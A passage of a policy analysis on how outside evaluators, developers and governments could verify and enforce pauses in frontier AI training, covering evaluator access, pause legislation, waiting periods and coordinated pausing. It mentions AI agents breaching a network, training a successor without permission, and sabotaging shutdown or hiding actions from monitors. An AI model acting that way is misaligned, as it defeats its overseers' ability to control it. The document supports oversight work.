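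The limit on architecture should not stop METR from checking a pause, since confirming that training has ended doesn't require knowing the model's design. The limit on customer data could be a bigger problem, because an evaluator might be unable to confirm that computing labelled as customer traffic really came from customers.

The public may also have to trust METR's findings without being able to check them. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited information about computing and training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. That information would show whether a training run had stopped.

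In its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR used this kind of access to learn roughly when each of the three unreleased models had finished training. An evaluator could date the end of a pause in the same way. But according to The Indian Express, METR knew the models only by codenames that Anthropic had supplied, so it depended on the company for at least some of its information. METR's access was also restricted, though Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic shared a lot more than METR had expected.

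In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that study was separate from the embedded programme. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of risk reports, monitoring systems and individual models up to 5 November, but no check of whether a company had paused.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi describes the terms of each, and the last column of the table lists ways the access under each agreement might help someone check a pause.

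| Organisation | Subject | Length | Possible use for checking a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Records of internal use |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Not stated | Dated checkpoints could reveal a gap in training |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Little |
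| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Signals from live training runs |

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. METR wanted a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than OpenAI agreed to.

Critics also say the access is far from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired,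 called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. The complaint still seems justified, since a few short projects with approved contacts give an outsider much less access than an employee has. thezvi thinks Anthropic has not fully kept its commitment either, though METR's access there is broader.

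An outside evaluator can check a pause without seeing everything an employee can see. Complete job logs from every cluster would be better evidence of whether a run had stopped than a year of Slack messages. But the evaluator could learn from the messages which clusters to ask about, or that a run had restarted under a different name.

Critics also doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers would spend most of their time just keeping up. That is a serious objection to a general audit of a laboratory, but answering a narrow question about named runs takes fewer people, particularly if software compares the logs.

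### Who pays and who may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Money can add to the pressure. Anthropic's conditions require evaluators to be independent of the company, for example by owning no shares in it and taking no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. It accepted free computing credits from AI companies in its early years, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI has compensated outside assessors with funding or subsidised computing, but has not tied payment to the results.

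Goodfire has closer ties to the companies. OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion in 2026, and Anthropic had invested $1 million in it the year before, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares it to contract work. The work may well improve safety, but a rival would have good reason to doubt Goodfire's word that OpenAI had paused.

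The right to publish was harder to agree on. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could write, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks. Under the terms Anthropic announced ten days later, it cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need its approval to publish.

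OpenAI has also become more open. After the summer visit, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed. Under the November terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

One of Apollo's conditions would limit what it could report during a pause. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a paused run had restarted, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

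Evaluators can also hold back to protect their relationship with a developer. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI for their Hugging Face investigation but needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that they had feared discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, and Amodei included embedded evaluators in his November outline for legislation.

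METR could confirm in a short report that certain runs had stopped between two dates, without revealing how the models worked. A developer might still object, because the dates would help rivals guess when its next model would arrive.

### Why rivals and governments need proof

A rival deciding whether to join a pause has to guess whether the first company has really stopped. Suppose the rival would gain G from a joint pause, compared with carrying on, but would lose H if it stopped while the other company secretly continued. If it believes the pause is real with probability q, it should join when

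q × G > (1 − q) × H, or q > H / (G + H)

If a rival would lose four times as much by pausing alone as it would gain from a joint pause, it must be more than 80% sure that the developer's pause is real before it pauses too. A blog post from the developer is unlikely to make it that sure, but a trusted evaluator with access to the developer's logs of its computing jobs might.

Quick detection also makes H smaller, since a company that cheats for a week gains far less than one that cheats for two months. A rival can join a pause with less risk if it knows it would discover cheating within days.

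Competitors can't easily read each other's logs, because these contain trade secrets and sharing them might break competition law. An evaluator could instead examine both companies and tell each only whether the other had stopped. One organisation can work with several rivals, as METR did when it studied misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make a joint pause harder to check, unless separate teams followed the same procedure.

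Checks between countries would be even harder. Chinese and American laboratories are unlikely to let evaluators from the other country work on site, so a pause involving both countries would depend more on the chip-based methods that engineers have yet to finish.

A government that orders a halt needs even stronger proof, because the company may not want to stop. Officials also cannot check a training run by trying to log in, as they could with Anthropic's models in June. But inspectors can demand records with a court's help, and a false report to a federal agency can lead to criminal charges, as it did for Cruise. Inspectors would have to keep checking throughout the halt, since a company could obey at first and restart later.

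### Whether checking delays the stop

Outside verification does not need to delay the initial pause. Engineers can end the jobs as soon as they are told to, and evaluators can read the logs afterwards. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests in July without needing outside confirmation.

The company needs its own quick check that every job has ended, and outsiders can help with it. An evaluator who found a forgotten run would help the company reach a full stop sooner. It is reasonable to delay a restart for outside confirmation, as aviation regulators delayed the 737 MAX's return to service.

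Verification would delay the start of a pause if a developer refused to stop until it had proof that its rivals had stopped too. All the companies could then keep training while they waited for one another. They could avoid this by stopping at an agreed time and checking immediately afterwards, with each free to resume if another had cheated.

Such a plan works only if the evaluators already have access. The announcement of METR's terms with Anthropic came 33 days after Amodei's commitment, and OpenAI's first, narrower agreements came 65 days after Altman's pledge. If negotiations of that length began only after an emergency, engineers could still stop the runs within hours, but rivals and officials might wait a month or two for proof that the runs had stopped.

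## Arrangements in which the developer stops first and the state enforces

A developer can stop its own work within hours, but it cannot make a rival stop, and it can restart whenever it likes. A state with the right law could halt rivals and control restarts, but would usually need longer to act. Several proposals therefore have the developer stop first and the government decide how far the halt extends and when it ends.

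| Arrangement | What starts it | Who stops the work | Who confirms | Who allows a restart | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to stop and report | A warning sign listed in law | The developer, at once | An agency, from the developer's records | The agency | The developer misreads or hides the sign |
| Evaluator's alert | The judgement of an embedded evaluator | The developer, on the agency's order | The evaluator | The agency | The evaluator sees too little, or hesitates |
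| Short emergency order | An agency's finding of danger | The developer, under threat of penalties | Inspectors | The agency, unless the order lapses first | Officials misuse the order, or it lapses too early |
| Waiting period | A new model finishes training | The developer, by not using the model for research | Anyone with records of internal use | Nobody, unless an agency extends the wait | Companies dispute which models count |
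| Coordinated pause | One company's model fails a safety test | Every participating developer | An auditor | Each developer, after meeting agreed conditions | Competition law, and companies that stay out |

### A duty to stop and report

Congress could require a company to stop when it sees any of a list of warning signs, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, a model tampering with its monitoring, or a serious alert that staff cannot clear within 30 minutes. The company would end the affected run, keep the logs and notify an agency the same day. It could restart once the agency agreed, or after a fixed period if the agency raised no objection.

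OpenAI already has a voluntary rule for stopping, its 30-minute rule. A law would add the notice and take away the company's power to decide when to restart. It would also remove some discretion that proved harmful in 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents moving through the company's network and let the test continue. A statutory list of triggers that included such movement would have required them to stop the test two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, though it is easier to know what to list in hindsight.

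A company that must stop whenever it finds a sign of runaway progress has a reason to look less hard for one. American aviation has a partial remedy. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to the Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could be just as lenient toward prompt reports and reserve its heavy fines for concealment. It would still not cover dangers that its drafters had not thought of.

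### An evaluator who can call the regulator

An embedded evaluator could alert officials when a company's managers fail to recognise a danger or don't want to report it. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but the examiners inside American banks work for the regulator, unlike the METR staff at Anthropic. The METR staff would need a legal right to tell officials what they see, regardless of their confidentiality terms.

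A right to publish is too slow for this purpose, because a careful report takes weeks to write and redact. An alert could be a phone call in which the caller names the run and says where to find its logs. Officials could then demand the logs and, if necessary, order a short stop while they read them.

Evaluators working inside the company could also make written reports harder to game. thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find difficult to fake, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping another for its own use. An evaluator on site can compare the report with what the staff do. But a law that relied on these evaluators would also have to stop the developer from choosing or dismissing them.

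### Emergency orders in the bills before Congress

Officials can act faster on thin evidence if their first order is short, because a mistaken order would then do limited damage. The order might last two weeks and lapse unless officials justified it to an independent reviewer. The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no such end date, and customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the bill closest to this design. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on 23 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to maintain the means to reduce a model's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut it down. After an incident, the homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then order a response proportionate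 to the danger. The developer's engineers would carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and logs, and confirm when they had finished. Officials could check their work through audits and on-site inspections.

That procedure leaves the engineering to the people who can do it fastest, but the bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors meant to address the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased prototype. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system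 in the previous year, and a model kept for research would not have earned that.

The triggers also fit runaway progress poorly, because fast progress by itself is not one of them. They include a model that sabotages a shutdown command or hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that expected to win a race could afford that for some time, so officials might still need a judge to enforce the order.

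Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports. The bill also creates an emergency shutdown power. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, warns that enforcement would rest with a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, and that if this official took no interest, nobody else could step in, because the bill would also displace state rules. Trahan has since circulated a summary of a revision that would let stricter state laws survive, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the revised text had not yet appeared.

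Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent testing of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but thinks it would let officials act too late. Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If models were doubling in capability every 12 days, officials who waited that long might have no time to serve an order.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules existed. Officials would not have to choose a trigger for the pause or wait until they noticed an incident, but the pause would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

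Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before this session ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to introduce it again. His chances in the House may then improve, since Democrats will control it and he will hold the party's fourth-highest post there. The Senate would still have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it, and the department would have 90 days after that to write the rules.

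### Amodei's plan to block training

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a limit on the pace of frontier development. Under the last, the government could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also considered capping the computing power used to make models more capable. He preferred thresholds, which an agency would set.

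Anthropic's June proposal mainly covered models nearing release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says that qualified third parties would have tested models before release, much as inspectors check aircraft, and that a government agency could have blocked or withdrawn dangerous ones. The November version also requires risk assessments before training and before internal use. If an agency could refuse a run before it started, nobody would have to find and stop thousands of running jobs.

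The June framework applied to developers that train with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test was useful for reaching unreleased models because a laboratory could meet it without selling anything. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, requires large revenue as well as costly training.

Some critics think the plan gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who could stop it. The June order to Anthropic gives this worry some support. A time limit on each order would help prevent misuse, but it wouldn't help if the regulator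 failed to act.

Others think it gives too little protection. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argue that judging models one at a time must fail because nobody can reliably predict what a model might do. They say companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's experience in biology supports their argument, since its tests there could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous. An inconclusive test would stop a run if the developer had to show that it was safe, but would let it continue if the agency had to show that it was dangerous.

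Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes much of the essay but does not trust Anthropic to support it in Congress. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. According to UA.News, one of the lobbyists later promised to revise the draft. Bullock's complaint is a reason to watch which bills Anthropic backs in 2027, but it does not count against the design.

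### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

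OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in five would lower the perplexity to 5, which is a better score. Engineers can calculate perplexity during pre-training, so a company could see a threshold approaching and stop before reaching it. Tests of dangerous skills usually take longer and may need a more finished model.

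The measure has serious weaknesses as a basis for a halt. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A reinforcement learning run could therefore make a model much more dangerous while barely changing its perplexity. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, but companies would have to agree on those as well.

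The statement also lacks enforcement, with no defined role for the government and no consequence for a company that crosses a threshold early. OpenAI complains that pausing in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Voluntary thresholds would not solve that problem, since a rival could agree to them and then interpret them loosely.

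### How long a new model should wait

A waiting period bars a developer from using a newly trained model to improve later ones until a set time has passed. Nobody has to notice a danger or declare an emergency for it to apply, so it is the only arrangement in the first table that would slow development when a model's only problem is that it makes research too fast.

Anthropic will apply a 14-day wait to each model that "advances the frontier". Lotz describes the wait as experimental, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. Amodei asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, and would let an agency extend it. Safety work could go ahead during both waits.

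Suppose each model helps to build the next, and each generation takes g days of work. If the developer then has to wait w days before using the new model, it can complete at most 365/(g + w) generations a year.

| Wait | Generations a year if g = 45 days | Generations a year if g = 5 days | Limit however fast the work becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 73 | None |
| 14 days | 6.2 | 19 | 26 |
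| 60 days | 3.5 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 90 days | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The 45-day wait is roughly as long as the gaps between the three models Anthropic finished training between July and October. At that pace, a 14-day wait would make little difference, while a 60-day wait would more than halve the number of model generations. The benefit grows as research speeds up, because the wait stays the same length while the work takes less time. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

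The formula exaggerates the effect of a wait because research continues in the meantime. Staff can keep using the previous model, and work on two generations can overlap. A wait also limits how often a new model becomes available for research, but not how much better each one is. This is partly why Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposal would still let progress accelerate dramatically. He is probably right about a 14-day wait, but a 90-day wait would significantly constrain self-improvement unless each generation were far better than the last.

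Officials could use a wait of 60 to 90 days after training to examine a model, but a 14-day wait would give them almost no time. Under a 15-day reporting rule such as California's, a company that found a serious problem on the last day of training could lawfully report it one day after the 14-day wait ended. With the longer wait, the agency would still have at least 45 days after receiving the report.

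Companies could argue over which models count. A developer might release its improvements in small steps, each too small to start the clock, or use an unfinished checkpoint for research before training officially ended. The safety exemption could be another loophole, since a tool that finds flaws in a training run can also make the run more productive. An evaluator with records of who used each model, and for what, could catch the crudest evasions.

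Freedom Bunker objects that a wait of 60 to 90 days is a large share of a lead when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But if all of them wait, their order need not change much. The objection is stronger for China, whose models Amodei puts six to 12 months behind. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers kept going. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei would offset this by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off its remote access to data centres. That might work, but officials would have to keep the controls tight as long as the waits continued.

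### When rivals agree to stop together

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers pause related work once they learn of the result. Researchers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place. Each company resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

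The paper sets out four versions. In the first, companies pause voluntarily, mainly because of public pressure. In the second, they agree beforehand to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The later versions are harder to set up but would be faster in an emergency because they leave less to decide.

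Pachocki's November proposal resembles the second version. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, he asked developers to commit to common limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

A promise between developers to pause together could break competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they produce. A joint pause would do that by holding back products that customers want. The companies could argue that they paused for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when an engineers' society claimed that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. A court might view a brief pause over a specific danger more favourably,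 but a general counsel who has to advise within hours will still worry about criminal charges and triple damages.

Alaga and Schuett regard competition law as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. A legal requirement mostly removes this obstacle, because a company that obeys a valid order has not made a deal with its competitors. The obstacle remains if the companies agree among themselves to obey a shared auditor.

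Each developer can also act alone. Sam Altman said in September that laboratories don't need to wait for a competition-law exemption before they start giving the public more confidence in their safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. That is reasonable for independent auditing and for a company's own pause, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may legally agree with each other to stop.

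Governments can approve an agreement between companies in advance. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition claims when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 for medical supplies in the pandemic, and took about three months from its first public meeting to a finished agreement. That spring, the competition authorities promised to answer requests for guidance about the pandemic within seven days. Even seven days is a long wait in an emergency, so companies would need the pausing rules approved before they had to use them.

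In a safer sequence, the developer that finds the danger stops on its own and tells an agency, not its competitors. The agency then decides whether the others must stop. The companies make no agreement with each other, and officials can withhold technical details that would show another company how to reproduce the dangerous capability.

### Preparing a halt before anyone needs it

All these arrangements assume that officials could enforce an order against a company that resisted. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, argues that governments should build that ability in advance. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), governments would need to track advanced chips, concentrate them in registered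 data centres and inspect those sites. They would also need to verify that chips are off or doing only permitted work, and to keep model weights from spreading beyond their reach.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher recommend building an "off switch" of this kind and then using it for an international halt. A reader who rejects the halt can still accept part of the argument for the switch. Registering data centres or fitting monitors takes months or years, so a government that starts after the alarm will be too late. If a government prepares early and nothing goes wrong, it has paid for inspections and equipment but has not given up the benefits of AI.

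A state with a switch that lets it see and stop most advanced computing could abuse that power against companies it dislikes, even without using the switch. The system would also become less effective over time, because better methods let developers train a given model with fewer chips, and a smaller site is easier to hide. For an American emergency involving a handful of companies, a much simpler version would help: a current list of their data centres and suppliers, the names of the engineers who can stop each cluster, and a yearly drill.

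### One alert, three routes

Suppose five frontier developers use the same new training method, and one of them discovers through monitoring that its agents have begun training a successor without permission. The law already lets an agency order a halt. No rival stops voluntarily, and each takes five hours to obey an order, about as long as Anthropic took in June. The combined route would then proceed as follows.

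| Time after the alert | Event |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The developer's monitoring raises the alert |
| Hour 1 | Staff cut off the agents' tools and end the run |
| Hour 24 | The agency receives notice, with the logs and a description of the method |
| Day 2 | An embedded evaluator confirms the stop, and officials ask the other four developers whether they use the method |
| Day 7 | The agency orders all five to stop using it |
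| Day 7, five hours later | The other four end their runs |
| Day 21 | A reviewer extends the order, which would otherwise lapse |

If the developer acts without the government, we assume that it pauses for 11 days, as OpenAI did in September, and then restarts, while its rivals keep working throughout. If the government acts without the developer's help, we assume that the developer keeps working, reports on day 15 and receives the order a week later with everyone else. The next table gives the total days of dangerous work by the five companies in the first 30 days. Its last two columns show how much the rivals' capability grows in that period before they stop, if it doubles every 120 days or every 12 days.

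| Route | First developer stops | Other four stop | Developer-days of dangerous work | Growth, 120 days | Growth, 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-pause alone | Hour 1, until day 11 | Never | 139 | 1.19 | 5.7 |
| Government alone | Day 22 | Day 22 | 111 | 1.14 | 3.6 |
| Combined | Hour 1 | Day 7 | 29 | 1.04 | 1.5 |

Almost all of the 29 days on the combined route come from the rivals' week of continued work. If the danger existed only at the first developer, the totals would be 19 days for the self-pause, 22 for the government and about an hour for the combination. The difference between the self-pause and the combination would then come entirely from the restart.

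The prospect of an order may also make the first developer more willing to stop. If it paused alone, it could fall behind by an unknown amount, but under this arrangement its rivals gain about a week. A company could abuse the system by raising a false alarm to halt a competitor's run. However, it would have to stop its own run first, and officials would see the logs within a day, so it would lose time and risk being caught. News of the alert might also leak before day 7, and a rival could rush to finish a run or copy its weights elsewhere.

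The result depends heavily on the law already being in place. If Congress had to pass one after the alert, the first month of the combined route would be much like a self-pause, with the developer also writing to the government. The alert also has to come on time. OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission 46 days before the breach of Hugging Face. A delay of that length at all five companies would add 230 developer-days to every route, about twice the difference between the best and worst routes.
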